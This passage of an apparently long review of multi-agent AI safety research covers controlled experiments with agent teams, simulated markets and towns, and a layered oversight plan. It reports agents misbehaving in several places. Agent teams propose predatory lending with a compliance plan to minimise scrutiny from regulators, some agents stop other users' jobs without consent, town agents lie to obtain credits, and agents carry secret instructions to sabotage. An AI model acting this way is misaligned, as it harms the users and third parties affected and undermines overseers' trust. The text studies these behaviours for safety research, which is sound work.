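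An opposing argument is that people worry more about risks they cannot analyse. According to bgarfinkel, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, many proposed threats to humanity seem plausible enough at first to deserve a probability of perhaps 10%, but most would look less alarming after careful study. If nobody can study a risk properly, people remain worried about it.

Suppose each risk starts with an estimate of 10%, and study would lower that to 1% in nine cases out of ten and raise it to 91% in the tenth. These outcomes average to the starting estimate, since 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91% = 10%. Most of the risks that researchers manage to analyse would then drop to 1%, while those they cannot analyse would stay at 10%. As bgarfinkel points out, it can still be rational to focus on the unanalysed risks, because any of them might belong in the 91% group.

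This doesn't contradict the method explanation, because a lack of method could both keep people anxious about a risk and keep them from working on it. That would roughly fit the evidence so far, in which experts give structural risks high ratings but there are few experiments. If so, the Delphi ratings may be high partly because nobody has had the means to do research that might lower them. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about risks with no historical record, including the concentration of power and misalignment.

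However, difficulty does not always deter researchers. bgarfinkel's main example of a risk that is hard to analyse is misaligned AI, which has attracted a great deal of research.

### Deception as a historical test

In 2023, research on deceptive AI lacked strong evidence, much as research on multipolar and structural risks does now. Researchers who cared about deception responded by developing the method they needed, model organisms. This suggests that a lack of method is not enough to keep a topic neglected.

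Arguments about structural risks also came early. Zwetsloot and Dafoe published theirs in 2019, four years before the model organisms proposal. But deception was much easier to study experimentally, since an experiment needed only one model and a training run. AI companies also wanted to know whether their own products could deceive them, and already employed people who could find out. Since both differences favoured research on deception, we can't tell from this case which mattered more. The case does suggest that the lack of a method often results from weak incentives or weak belief in the risk, as well as causing neglect.

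Lack of method therefore seems to explain only part of the neglect. It best explains why some researchers take gradual disempowerment seriously but do nothing about it. It is a poor explanation for the shortage of experiments on small groups of agents, since these were already cheap to run, and it cannot explain why so few people have tried to build better methods.

### What would separate the explanations

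The explanations differ in what they predict once good tools for studying groups of agents become cheap.

| Main cause of neglect | What should happen when good tools are cheap |
|---|---|
| Lack of method | Research grows quickly wherever the tools apply, including inside AI companies, while topics without tools stay neglected |
| Employers' incentives | Universities and publicly funded institutes use the tools, but companies mostly do not |
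| A habit of avoidance | Newcomers take up the topic more readily than established researchers |
| Doubt, or reliance on future AI | Little changes until new evidence alters people's expectations |

Counting papers after new tools appear would not show whether lack of method explains the neglect, because people build tools when they are already becoming interested in a topic. A funder could test this better by randomly assigning researchers to receive either a ready-made simulation with engineering support or a grant of equal value for any safety research. If the simulation group later did much more multi-agent work, including after the support ended, lack of method would look like an important cause.

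A cheaper survey could ask safety researchers how likely they think each risk is, how much progress they believe they could make on it, whether their employer would support the work, and what they work on now. If those who avoid structural risks think they are likely but see no way to make progress, that would support the method explanation. If they mostly think these risks are unlikely, better tools would mainly help to find out whether they are right.

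## Controlled experiments on small groups of AI agents

Researchers can study how AI agents behave together by building a small group of them and changing one thing at a time. They keep the model fixed and vary the number of agents, what each agent knows or what rules apply. They measure a result for the whole group, such as average travel time or the number of finished jobs. Because the model stays the same, a difference between two groups must come from how the researchers arranged them. Five studies from 2026 use this method, which can detect harms that occur even when no agent does anything wrong by itself.

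These experiments produce less evidence than their size suggests. A group of 50 agents that makes 59 rounds of choices yields 2,950 decisions, but the agents affect one another, so the whole run is one observation. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026), eight copies of one model received short private briefings and then discussed a budget for 30 rounds. The discussion shifted their answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire by about 0.9 points, summed over five traits, compared with copies that had the same briefings but no discussion. Copies that wrote alone for just as long shifted by about 0.7 points, so talking to others may explain only a small part of the change. Whatever caused the shift, agents that respond to each other share a history, so researchers should count each group as one observation.

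### One agent against a team

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks both to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Ten tasks called for a business proposal from a simulated consultancy, and each resembled a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. The other two called for software. One program recommends news articles, and the false articles tend to get the most views. The other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. A language model graded the proposals for business value and for ethics, using the principles Anthropic trains Claude to follow.

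In one task, a regional bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. The single agent declined to target the most profitable customers, saying this would be predatory lending, and proposed financial-health programmes instead. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and selling them 18-month loans with automatic offers to refinance, and it added a compliance plan to minimise scrutiny from regulators. In their blog post on the study, Shen and colleagues report that the team scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics, compared with 0.1 and 1.0 for the single agent.

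Some of this gap arises because refusals get a perfect ethics score and single agents refused more often. In teams, the willing agents stopped emailing those that refused. But when Shen and colleagues removed every refusal from the consultancy results, the gap fell only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point ethics scale. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also scored the teams' proposals lower, at 0.38 on average against 0.72 for single agents.

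The team's size and structure made little difference, but the choice of model made a large one. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on sepsis, but stayed at 0.14 on the news task. OpenAI's GPT models showed a gap in only some scenarios. Better training of individual models can therefore remove a team's extra misbehaviour, but a developer would have to test the team to learn on which tasks the training had worked.

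A team also differs from a single agent in several ways at once, including the agents' roles, what each of them sees and how often they call the model. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) isolated the effect of a single message. Zhu saved advice written by some agents in a team, then gave the agent that had to act either that advice, a neutral message in the same format, or nothing. When this agent already had a safe option, it broke the rules in 21.4% of cases with the real advice, 5.0% with the neutral message and 1.0% with no message. When it needed information from the others to act safely, the real advice raised safe completions by 74 percentage points compared with no message. Communication can therefore make the same kind of team more or less safe, depending on what its members need from each other. The figures don't show how common either situation is, because Zhu designed the tasks to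 produce both.

### Diffusion of responsibility

The transcripts in the AI organizations study suggested that agents in a team often treated ethics as somebody else's job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, where each person in a group feels less need to deal with a problem because others could do it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this explains why teams do worse, and tried remedies.

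Their software team had one manager, which divided the work among eight coders. In the sepsis task, the program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both goals was impossible because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to sacrifice, and the safety score was the share of sepsis cases their program caught.

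Teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, scored 59 percentage points lower than a single Mythos Preview agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models. But on the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the gaps for the other models ranged from 12 to 17 points. Neither a model's general ability nor its result on another task predicted how well its teams would do.

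Srinivasan and colleagues tested this explanation with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate behaviour. Another language model read the transcripts of each run and noted whether any agent had tested the complete program, discovered that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. The researchers then estimated how much better single agents scored than teams, first ignoring these behaviours and then comparing runs that matched on them. If single agents do better because they more often test the program, discover the harm and try to fix it, their advantage should shrink as the analysis accounts for each behaviour.

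| Behaviours taken into account | Single agent's remaining advantage on sepsis |
|---|---|
| None | 24.1 points |
| Testing | 18.4 points |
| Testing and discovery | 16.8 points |
| Testing, discovery and attempted fix | 3.9 points |

The three behaviours account for (24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1, or 84%, of the advantage. This percentage is weaker evidence than the 24.1-point difference itself. Srinivasan and colleagues randomly assigned runs to a single agent or a team, so the total difference is a causal effect of working in a team. They didn't randomly assign the three behaviours, so something else could explain both the behaviours and the scores. For example, a clear plan from the manager might lead to both more fixes and a better program, without the fixes being the reason the program is better. Most of the drop also comes from attempted fixes, which are closely tied to the final score. And the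 model that labelled the transcripts had access to how each run ended, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to support them with quotations.

On the news task, the same three behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, and that share was not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility has similar limits as an explanation of human behaviour. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) notes that some bystanders later say they had not expected anyone else to help. People also hold back in groups when deciding whether to take a free coupon, a choice that involves no responsibility to spread across the group.

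The evidence on remedies is firmer, because the researchers did assign those. Neither a group chat nor having agents review each other's work reliably helped, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document of safety requirements and appointed one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file. This brought teams back to the single-agent range on sepsis, and close to it on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety did not close the sepsis gap, which is what one would expect if shared responsibility tends to disappear.

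The safety document seems to work differently, probably by making each coder more cautious. It improved the sepsis score even though it hardly changed how often agents tested the program or found problems.

### One agent for each user

The agents in those teams all worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different users with different goals. Its 77 scenarios cover researchers who share a computing budget, patients who need urgent appointments at a full clinic, people who arrange a joint meal or trip, and programmers who want their fixes merged before a deadline. In each scenario, the study compared one coordinator acting for everybody with a team of separate agents, one for each user.

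The difference was largest for the computing budget. With Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for a team whose agents could message each other and 7% for one whose agents could not. Many agents in larger teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, a cheaper Anthropic model, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

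GPT and Qwen agents interfered too much. They stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores than comparable runs without it, so a group can score well even when some of its members are treated badly.

Agents sometimes did worse when they could communicate more. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded in 69.5% of cases when they could message each other and in 81% when they could not. They shared the patients' notes in both conditions.

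Some failures had mundane causes. When users ordered a meal or booked a trip together, one of them made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did. In at least 94% of completed team runs, somebody sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but because of how the software delivered messages, that agent received it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 runs with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, and 73% of them succeeded. But about 46% also succeeded when rerun unchanged. The rule therefore fixed only about 28% of the failed runs, and without the unchanged reruns it would have looked more than twice as effective.

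The coordinator has an advantage in this comparison because it sees every user's request. Even so, better instructions at the clinic, including one not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, raised the success rate of teams of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Researchers can give every agent in a laboratory those instructions, but outside it somebody would have to persuade or compel users, and the companies that supply their agents, to adopt them.

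### Why identical agents crowd together

Agents can also produce a bad result without communicating with each other. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents choose between two identical roads every day. When n of the N drivers take a road, the trip takes 20 + 80 × n/N minutes, so everyone travels for 60 minutes if the drivers split evenly. All the agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent had its own travel times from the past five days, and all of them received the same message each day.

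When the message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average journey took 64 minutes. The average rose to 95 minutes when the researchers added a sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see the same information and switch to that road, so it might become congested. With the warning, about 96% of the agents ended up on one road. Travel time rose in all ten pairs of runs, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if the warning had no effect.

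Suppose 47 agents are on road A and three are on road B. Road A takes 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. An agent that moved to road B alone would be the fourth driver there and would take 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes, saving about 69 minutes. The jam is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. Even so, hardly any of the agents on road A switched.

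The likely reason is that the warning leads each agent to expect the others to switch. Since they all run on the same model and read the same sentence, they all reach that conclusion and stay on A. B remains almost empty, so the forecast prevents what it predicts. The next morning's message names B again with the same warning, and the cycle repeats.

The agents did not learn from experience either. The jam lasted for all 100 days of the longest runs. In smaller groups, an agent occasionally tried the empty road but went back to the crowded one the next day. Ezaki and colleagues examined the reasons agents gave in one run, and 89% mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. This fits the explanation, though a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its choice.

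The result depends on the message, who receives it and the model. When only five of 20 agents received the warning and the rest saw plain travel times, the average trip took 65 minutes, compared with 71 minutes when all 20 saw only travel times. The warning added just 3 to 5 minutes for small models from Anthropic and Google. GPT-5.4 mini avoided the worst of the jam when it could reason before answering, but the newer GPT-6 Luna, which reasons by default, jammed one road even *without* the warning. Every version of the experiment told agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to second-guess one another.

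Groups of 20 people who received the warning averaged 62 minutes. Some of them consistently took the recommended road and others consistently avoided it, and these tendencies roughly cancelled out. Ezaki and colleagues then put people and agents in the same groups of 20, with these average travel times in minutes:

| Agents in the group | Whole group | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 |
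| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 |

People gradually learned to use the road that the agents avoided. In groups with 15 agents, people took it 91% of the time. With ten agents, the group average looks almost ideal, but the agents' journeys took about nine minutes longer than the people's. If the agents had been driving for clients, those clients would have had longer journeys than the people who drove themselves. The comparison between groups is imperfect because the number of agents in a group was related to when the researchers recruited its human players.

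Accurate and useful information can cause crowding too. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), the same three researchers gave nine agents one job each to finish before a deadline and had them choose between two servers. Server A had just recovered from a failure and could process six jobs, although the official status report still listed it as down. Server B could process two. Every agent saw a record of a job that had recently succeeded on A.

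If m agents choose A and b choose B, the group finishes min(m, 6) + min(b, 2) jobs. Nine agents finish eight jobs if seven choose A and two choose B, but only six if they all choose A. In that case, each agent has a two-in-three chance of success, and any one of them could guarantee success by switching to B. With four of the five models, nearly every agent still chose A. With the fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, agents tended to choose B, the smaller server, and finished even fewer jobs.

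These agents had identical prompts and could not see each other's choices, so nothing distinguished them. If each agent picks A at random with the same probability, the group can average at most 7.40 jobs, when that probability is about 74%. To do reliably better, the agents need something that differs between them. Ezaki and colleagues added a number to each prompt without explaining its purpose. In one condition, all nine agents in a group had the same number, and in another, each had a different one. Both conditions used the same set of prompts, divided differently among the groups.

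| Jobs finished, out of a possible eight | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Different numbers clearly helped two of the four models. The results for Sol show why testing agents one at a time is not enough. Sol agents chose server A 160 times out of 216 when their group shared a number and 158 times when the group had different numbers. Testing the agents one at a time with these prompts would have found almost no difference in their choices, yet the groups with different numbers finished about 40% more jobs.

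Sending every job to server A did not always waste capacity. The server could handle them all when only six were waiting, or when the agents had a second round to try again.

### What small experiments can support

Researchers can rerun these experiments with one sentence or one rule changed, which nobody can do with a society. This is the experiments' great strength, because it lets researchers show that a mechanism exists and that a particular intervention alters it. They often can't show this with data from real markets, such as the prices at German petrol stations. In a similar debate among economists, List (2026) argues in *Don’t Give Up on Lab Experiments* that field experiments, however well designed, cannot fill the gap left by abandoning the laboratory.

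A mechanism found in these experiments may still be rare or unimportant. The researchers chose situations in which goals conflict or capacity runs short, and the size of the effect varied between models in every study. Shen and colleagues claim only that realistic scenarios exist in which an agent's good behaviour does not carry over to a team. Nobody can estimate from these results how often real teams will misbehave.

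The experiments are also short and have low stakes. The longest road runs covered 100 simulated days, and each agent remembered only five of them, whereas gradual disempowerment would unfold over years. No borrower lost money through the team's lending plan. Even modest studies use a lot of compute. Running 74 of the *Worse Together* scenarios once each with a team of Opus 5 agents uses about 3.4 billion tokens. Larger simulated worlds can include more agents and longer histories, but make it harder to tell what caused a result.

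Small experiments also mostly leave out institutions. The researcher sets the rules and the agents can't change them, whereas a real city might respond to the traffic jam with a toll, and a real bank might lobby to weaken the lending laws. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that today's institutions assume oversight at human speed is sufficient, and expects agents to take over some of them entirely.

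Finally, selection by users could make the problems better or worse. Commuters whose agents took 80 minutes while their neighbours took 44 would probably stop using those agents, and the jam would clear. But a bank that cared only about profit would prefer the team, with its business score of 0.8, to the single agent, which scored 0.1, so competition would spread the less ethical system. Researchers could study this fairly easily by letting simulated clients change agents every few rounds, but none of the five studies did so.

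## Simulated markets and towns of AI agents

Researchers have to build larger simulations to study institutions, longer histories and more agents. Several groups have built markets and towns in which every participant is an AI agent.

### Two uses of "sandbox economy"

*Virtual Agent Economies*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, uses "sandbox economy" to mean a contained market for testing AI agents. It also uses the term for a live market where agents do real work for people, behind barriers that keep failures from spreading.

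They classify these economies by origin and by permeability. An economy is intentional if somebody designed it, and emergent if it arose as people adopted agents. It is permeable to the extent that events inside it can affect the human economy, and vice versa.

| | Mostly impermeable | Mostly permeable |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | A sealed test market | A live market with monitored links to the outside |
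| Emergent | Agents that trade mainly with one another because dealing with people is awkward | Agents that simply take part in the human economy |

Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading for an emergent, permeable economy of AI agents. They worry about something like the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that researchers have linked to automated trading. In a permeable economy, a crash among agents could spread to everyone else. One barrier would be a separate currency for agents, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money. But no single firm decides how permeable the economy is, and each may gain by connecting its agents to more customers. The barrier also can't be complete, because agents in a fully sealed economy could do nothing useful for people.

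*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) puts a sandbox economy at the centre of a safety plan. The plan addresses the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, first appears in a network of specialised agents. Nobody might notice when the network reached that point, since no single agent in it would pass a test for general intelligence. The plan has four layers of defence:

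- Market rules limit what agents can do. Agents get outside data only through approved channels, people check important actions, and automatic circuit breakers slow or stop trading when activity surges.
- Each agent must meet minimum standards before it enters, such as resisting manipulation and stopping when told to.
- Human and automated overseers watch for collusion, concentrated resources and sudden jumps in what groups of agents can do together.
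- Liability law, insurance and international agreements enforce accountability from outside the market.

The layers protect well only if they fail for mostly unrelated reasons. If each of the four layers misses 10% of dangerous events, and the misses are independent, one event in 10,000 (0.1⁴) gets past all of them. But the agents and their automated overseers might run on the same model and so share its flaws. If 1% of dangerous events exploit a flaw that defeats every layer, about one event in 100 gets through.

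The plan also has what Tomašev and colleagues call a leakage problem. The market is valuable because it affects the real world, but any channel through which it does so could also let harm out. Human approval may not solve this, because agents could send more requests than people can check. Safety checks also take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose customers to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, but this works only if customers will pay extra for them. Many of the proposed measures are still undeveloped, and the plan is to test market designs in narrow, controllable settings first.

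### A market of shopping agents

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace is an open-source platform for such trials. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) filled it with up to 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses. An assistant agent shops for each customer, and a service agent sells for each business. The assistant knows what its customer wants and roughly what that should cost, but not which businesses sell it. The service agent knows its own menu and prices, but not the customer's budget.

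The agents have five actions: search, send a text message, send an order proposal, pay, and check for new messages. Suppose a customer wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's assistant searches, gets a page of ten restaurants with short descriptions, and messages some of them to ask about seating and music. The restaurants' agents reply and send proposals that list items and prices. The assistant then pays for the proposal it prefers. Agents don't take turns, so some proposals arrive earlier than others.

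Bansal and colleagues score each purchase by how much the customer gains:

U = V × F − P

P is the price. V is what the order is worth to the customer, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. If flautas cost $11 on average, V is $22. A customer who pays $10 at a restaurant that meets every requirement gains $12, while one who pays $8 at a restaurant without the required live music loses $8. Consumer welfare, the study's main population-level outcome, is the sum of these gains and losses.

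When the platform gave each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. With ordinary search, the leading commercial models did worse but still beat the simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. Raising the number of search results from three to 100 cut welfare by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

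The assistants also accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gives a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was below that range in the mildest case, where GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5.

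If real assistants behaved this way, businesses would have more reason to answer quickly than to cut prices or improve quality. The experiment found a bias that could start a race for speed, but it could not observe the race because the simulated businesses could not learn from past sales. A test of one assistant can detect the same bias. *PriceBench* (2026), a benchmark for the preferences of AI booking agents, checks for it before measuring anything else, because if a model always takes the first offer, its choices are not evidence of what it prefers. The simulated market was useful for identifying which habit to test in individual assistants.

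*BazaarBench* (2026) simulates markets of 100 agents each, who buy and sell second-hand goods taken from real eBay listings. After 30 simulated days, the researchers save the market and run several copies of it for another week. They can add a new rule to one copy and compare it with another that doesn't have the rule. Because the copies share their first 30 days, the comparison shows how the rule affects that particular market, and another market might respond differently.

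### Five towns that differed only in their models

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built a simulated town with more than 40 locations and ran five copies for 15 days each. Every copy had the same rules, starting resources and ten characters. Four copies each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

At the start of a turn, an agent sees the time and weather, its neighbours' locations and rough wealth, its role, relationships and memories, and its current needs. It then acts through more than 120 tools, one call at a time, until it ends the turn. Many tools work only in certain places. For example, an agent has to be at the town hall to vote. An agent dies if its energy reaches zero, and recharging costs credits. Agents earn credits by presenting their achievements to their peers, who vote on them. They can also give credits away or steal them. If 70%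 approve, agents can change the constitution or remove another agent.

Akkil and colleagues tracked eleven indicators, including survival, crime, voting, inequality, relationships and deception. The towns turned out very differently:

| Model | Survivors out of ten | Punches, thefts and arson | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
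| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout | Moderate, with real disagreement |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Rose fast until the agents died | A few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Very few | None |
| All four models | 3 | Rose fast, then levelled off | The most votes, but close to deadlock |

The Claude town had the most confirmed lies, even though it looks like the best result. In 18 messages, agents begged for credits by claiming to have none when the town's accounts showed that they had some. The 98% approval rate is not obviously healthy either, since agents were instructed not to vote for everything.

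Counting lies was difficult. A language model flagged suspicious actions, and the researchers then checked them against the town's records. They confirmed only 12 of the 28 flags in the mixed town, partly because the model had flagged truthful complaints about thefts. Repetition also inflated the counts, since a false claim sent to five neighbours produced five flags. The Claude town's 29 flags came from only about six episodes, and 11 of those flags were for openly declared experiments with false claims.

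Some agents behaved differently when they shared a town with agents built on other models. Rule-breaking fell from 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. It fell from 5.3% to 4.2% for Gemini agents and rose from zero to 0.04% for Claude agents. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift and conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the norms of those around it.

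The evidence that Claude drifted is thin. It consists of one threat and two thefts by a single agent, Kade, against Flora, a Gemini agent that had burned down Kade's home twice. Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude town and 4,122 in the mixed town. If each offence had been equally likely to occur at any of those 5,948 actions, all three would have occurred in the mixed town 33% of the time (4,122/5,948, cubed). The three offences were also part of the same quarrel, so they are weaker evidence than three separate incidents.

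The change in Grok's behaviour is much larger, but it has several possible causes. Violence in the Grok town led to more violence. On the first day, one agent punched another and was punched back within the minute. Neighbours that did not retaliate could have stopped this escalation without changing any agent's norms. The mixed town also used Grok for only three of the ten characters, and some roles encourage conflict more than others. Comparing the same three characters in both towns would remove that difference. Researchers could separate provocation from norms by putting one Grok agent among scripted neighbours that either do or do not hit back.

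### A simulated democracy under attack

Another group of researchers tested a procedure instead of a model, asking whether democratic decision-making could withstand saboteurs no matter who took part. In Critch's terms, they treated democracy as a robust agent-agnostic process.

Ten agents invested shared resources over 30 rounds, and the group's survival depended on choosing well. Prediction markets gave them imperfect information about which investments were promising. Some agents had secret instructions to shrink the group's resources while appearing reasonable. The researchers varied the share of saboteurs from 0% to 90% and tried three systems: direct voting, elected representatives, and "liquid" democracy, in which agents could delegate decisions based on past performance.

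The systems broke down only when saboteurs made up a very large share of the group. The procedures may have been robust, but the saboteurs also kept drifting back towards cooperation despite their instructions. Under simple majority voting, saboteurs who always backed the worst option would control every decision once they outnumbered the others. If a group survives well beyond that point, the attack was probably weak. Scripted saboteurs, which would not drift, would test the procedures better, at least against crude attacks. The experiment provides little evidence about how well real democracies would resist manipulation by AI.

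### How far the results carry over

Unlike simulations in which models play humans, these don't require researchers to assume that a model behaves like a person, because an AI shopping agent in a test market is the same kind of thing as one in a real market. How well the results hold outside the simulation still depends on the number of simulated worlds, the prompts, the model, and what the simulation leaves out.

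As with small groups, the sample size is the number of independent worlds, not the number of agents. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, placed 100 agents in a simulated district of Pokhara, Nepal, and recorded 2.44 million decisions, but each main condition had only nine runs. When they swapped the underlying model in nine matched pairs of runs, every outcome they measured changed, with a p-value of 0.0039, the lowest that nine pairs can give in this kind of test. If the model made no difference, an outcome would be equally likely to rise or fall in each pair, so the chance of all nine moving the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 256. With only one pair, the same calculation gives a probability of 1, so the result would be no evidence that the model mattered.

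The published figures for Emergence World come from one run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the broad pattern held, which makes the largest differences between towns more credible, but not small differences in crime rates. Magentic Marketplace ran each experiment five times, which is enough to detect an effect as large as first-proposal bias.

The length of a run can also change the conclusion. After two weeks in the Pokhara simulation, the agents' wealth ranking was almost the same as at the start, with a correlation of 0.964. The correlation fell to 0.832 in runs of 12 weeks and 0.752 in a single run of 26 weeks. From a two-week run alone, researchers would have concluded that the hierarchy was fixed, when it was slowly changing. Researchers who want to observe gradual disempowerment in a simulation face the same problem, and they don't know how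 long the run needs to be.

Small details of the set-up can create an apparent effect. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, re-examined their own simulation of hotel bookings, in which two rules for sellers had seemed to raise total welfare. One rule stopped sellers from asking about a buyer's budget, and the other stopped them from forcing extras into the basic package. But sellers under these rules had also used a different offer format, which let buyers choose extras one by one. When every seller used the same format, the gains changed sharply:

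| Size of model (parameters) | Original gain in welfare | Gain with the same format for all |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +87.4 | +7.2 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 |

Telling a seller to pursue profit harder did not reliably work either. In a small check, a seller told to do so earned less than one with the standard instructions. Zhu and Chang then replaced the language model with scripted sellers. The rules lowered welfare when the seller maximised profit efficiently, and raised it when the seller forced buyers to take extras that cost more than they were worth. The value of the rules therefore depends on how sellers actually behave, which the simulation took as given. The language models were small and old, but using a newer one would not fix a comparison that changes two things at once.

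Emergence World's prompts also make its violence hard to interpret. They tell agents that punching someone can increase their influence, but also that violence is a crime. One character's role is to "manufacture productive conflict", and another's is to take what it can. The differences between models are still informative, since every town had the same prompts, but the amount of violence does not predict how agents would behave in an office.

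Each agent reads in the first line of the prompt that it lives in "an agent civilization", so it has strong reason to think the town is artificial. Models often recognise tests even without such a hint. Some might treat arson as part of a game, while others might behave especially well because they suspect someone is watching. An agent that works this out can also tell the others. None of the eleven indicators measures whether agents suspect a test. Researchers could look for signs of this by presenting the same choices as ordinary business tasks and comparing the results, though agents might recognise that version as a test too.

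These worlds contain no people except simulated ones. Emergence World lets in live news, weather and web pages, but nobody outside depends on what its agents decide. Gradual disempowerment is a change in the relationship between people and institutions, so a town without people can't show it. A simulated market can show that agents crash prices, but not whether anyone loses a job or voters demand new rules as a result. In the Pokhara simulation, multiplying the arrival rate of tourists by 12 raised business revenue 4.6-fold but had no detectable effect on wages, and agents changed the prices of only 0.3% of menu items. Real employees might have asked for a raise or left. If AI agents ran real businesses, their human workers and customers would push back in ways the simulation omits.

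### Five requirements for a testbed

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, sets out five requirements. A testbed should scale to realistic numbers of agents and varieties of tools, capture the behaviour of frontier agents, let researchers work out when to trust its results, contain dangerous behaviour, and allow others to reproduce its experiments. Neither platform meets all five:

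| Requirement | Magentic Marketplace | Emergence World |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Mostly met: 400 agents, but only five actions | Partly met: more than 120 tools, but only ten agents |
| Fidelity | Partly met: several frontier models of 2025, but agents don't learn from past purchases | Partly met: long memories and many tools, but cheaper models |
| External validity | Not met | Not met |
| Safety | Met: invented customers and no real money | Mostly met: simulated crimes, but agents have some internet access |
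| Reproducibility | Mostly met: open code, synthetic data and repeated runs | Partly met: published prompts and logs, but live news and one reported run per town |

Results on both platforms also become harder to reproduce over time, because companies retire the models. Researchers have to trade scale against fidelity, since both use the same computing budget. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests using smaller models trained to imitate frontier agents, but researchers would then have to show that the imitations also interact like the originals. Matching each agent's average choices would not be enough, because in the experiment with two servers, GPT-6.1 Sol agents made almost the same choices overall in two conditions, yet their groups finished very different numbers of jobs.

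External validity is the hardest requirement to meet because running more simulations cannot establish it. Researchers need to compare their results with the behavior of live agents, for example on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or in a monitored sandbox economy where agents do real business. A good test would use a prediction made in advance. For example, if first-proposal bias matters outside the laboratory, sellers' response times should fall faster on platforms that admit AI shoppers than on similar platforms that don't, and fast sellers should gain customers even when their prices are no better.

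## Agent populations observed in real use

A live platform can have thousands of times more agents than a simulated town. The agents' owners have different aims, and some have money or private data at stake. But researchers can't control who takes part or why, and often they can't tell whether an agent or a person took an action they observed.

### Moltbook

The most studied case is Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where agents post in topical forums, comment and vote. It opened in late January 2026. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging. An owner writes the agent's personality and rules in text files. A "heartbeat" wakes the agent at intervals to read the site and decide whether to post. Within days of Moltbook's opening, agents had apparently founded a religion, discussed their own consciousness and published manifestos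 against humanity.

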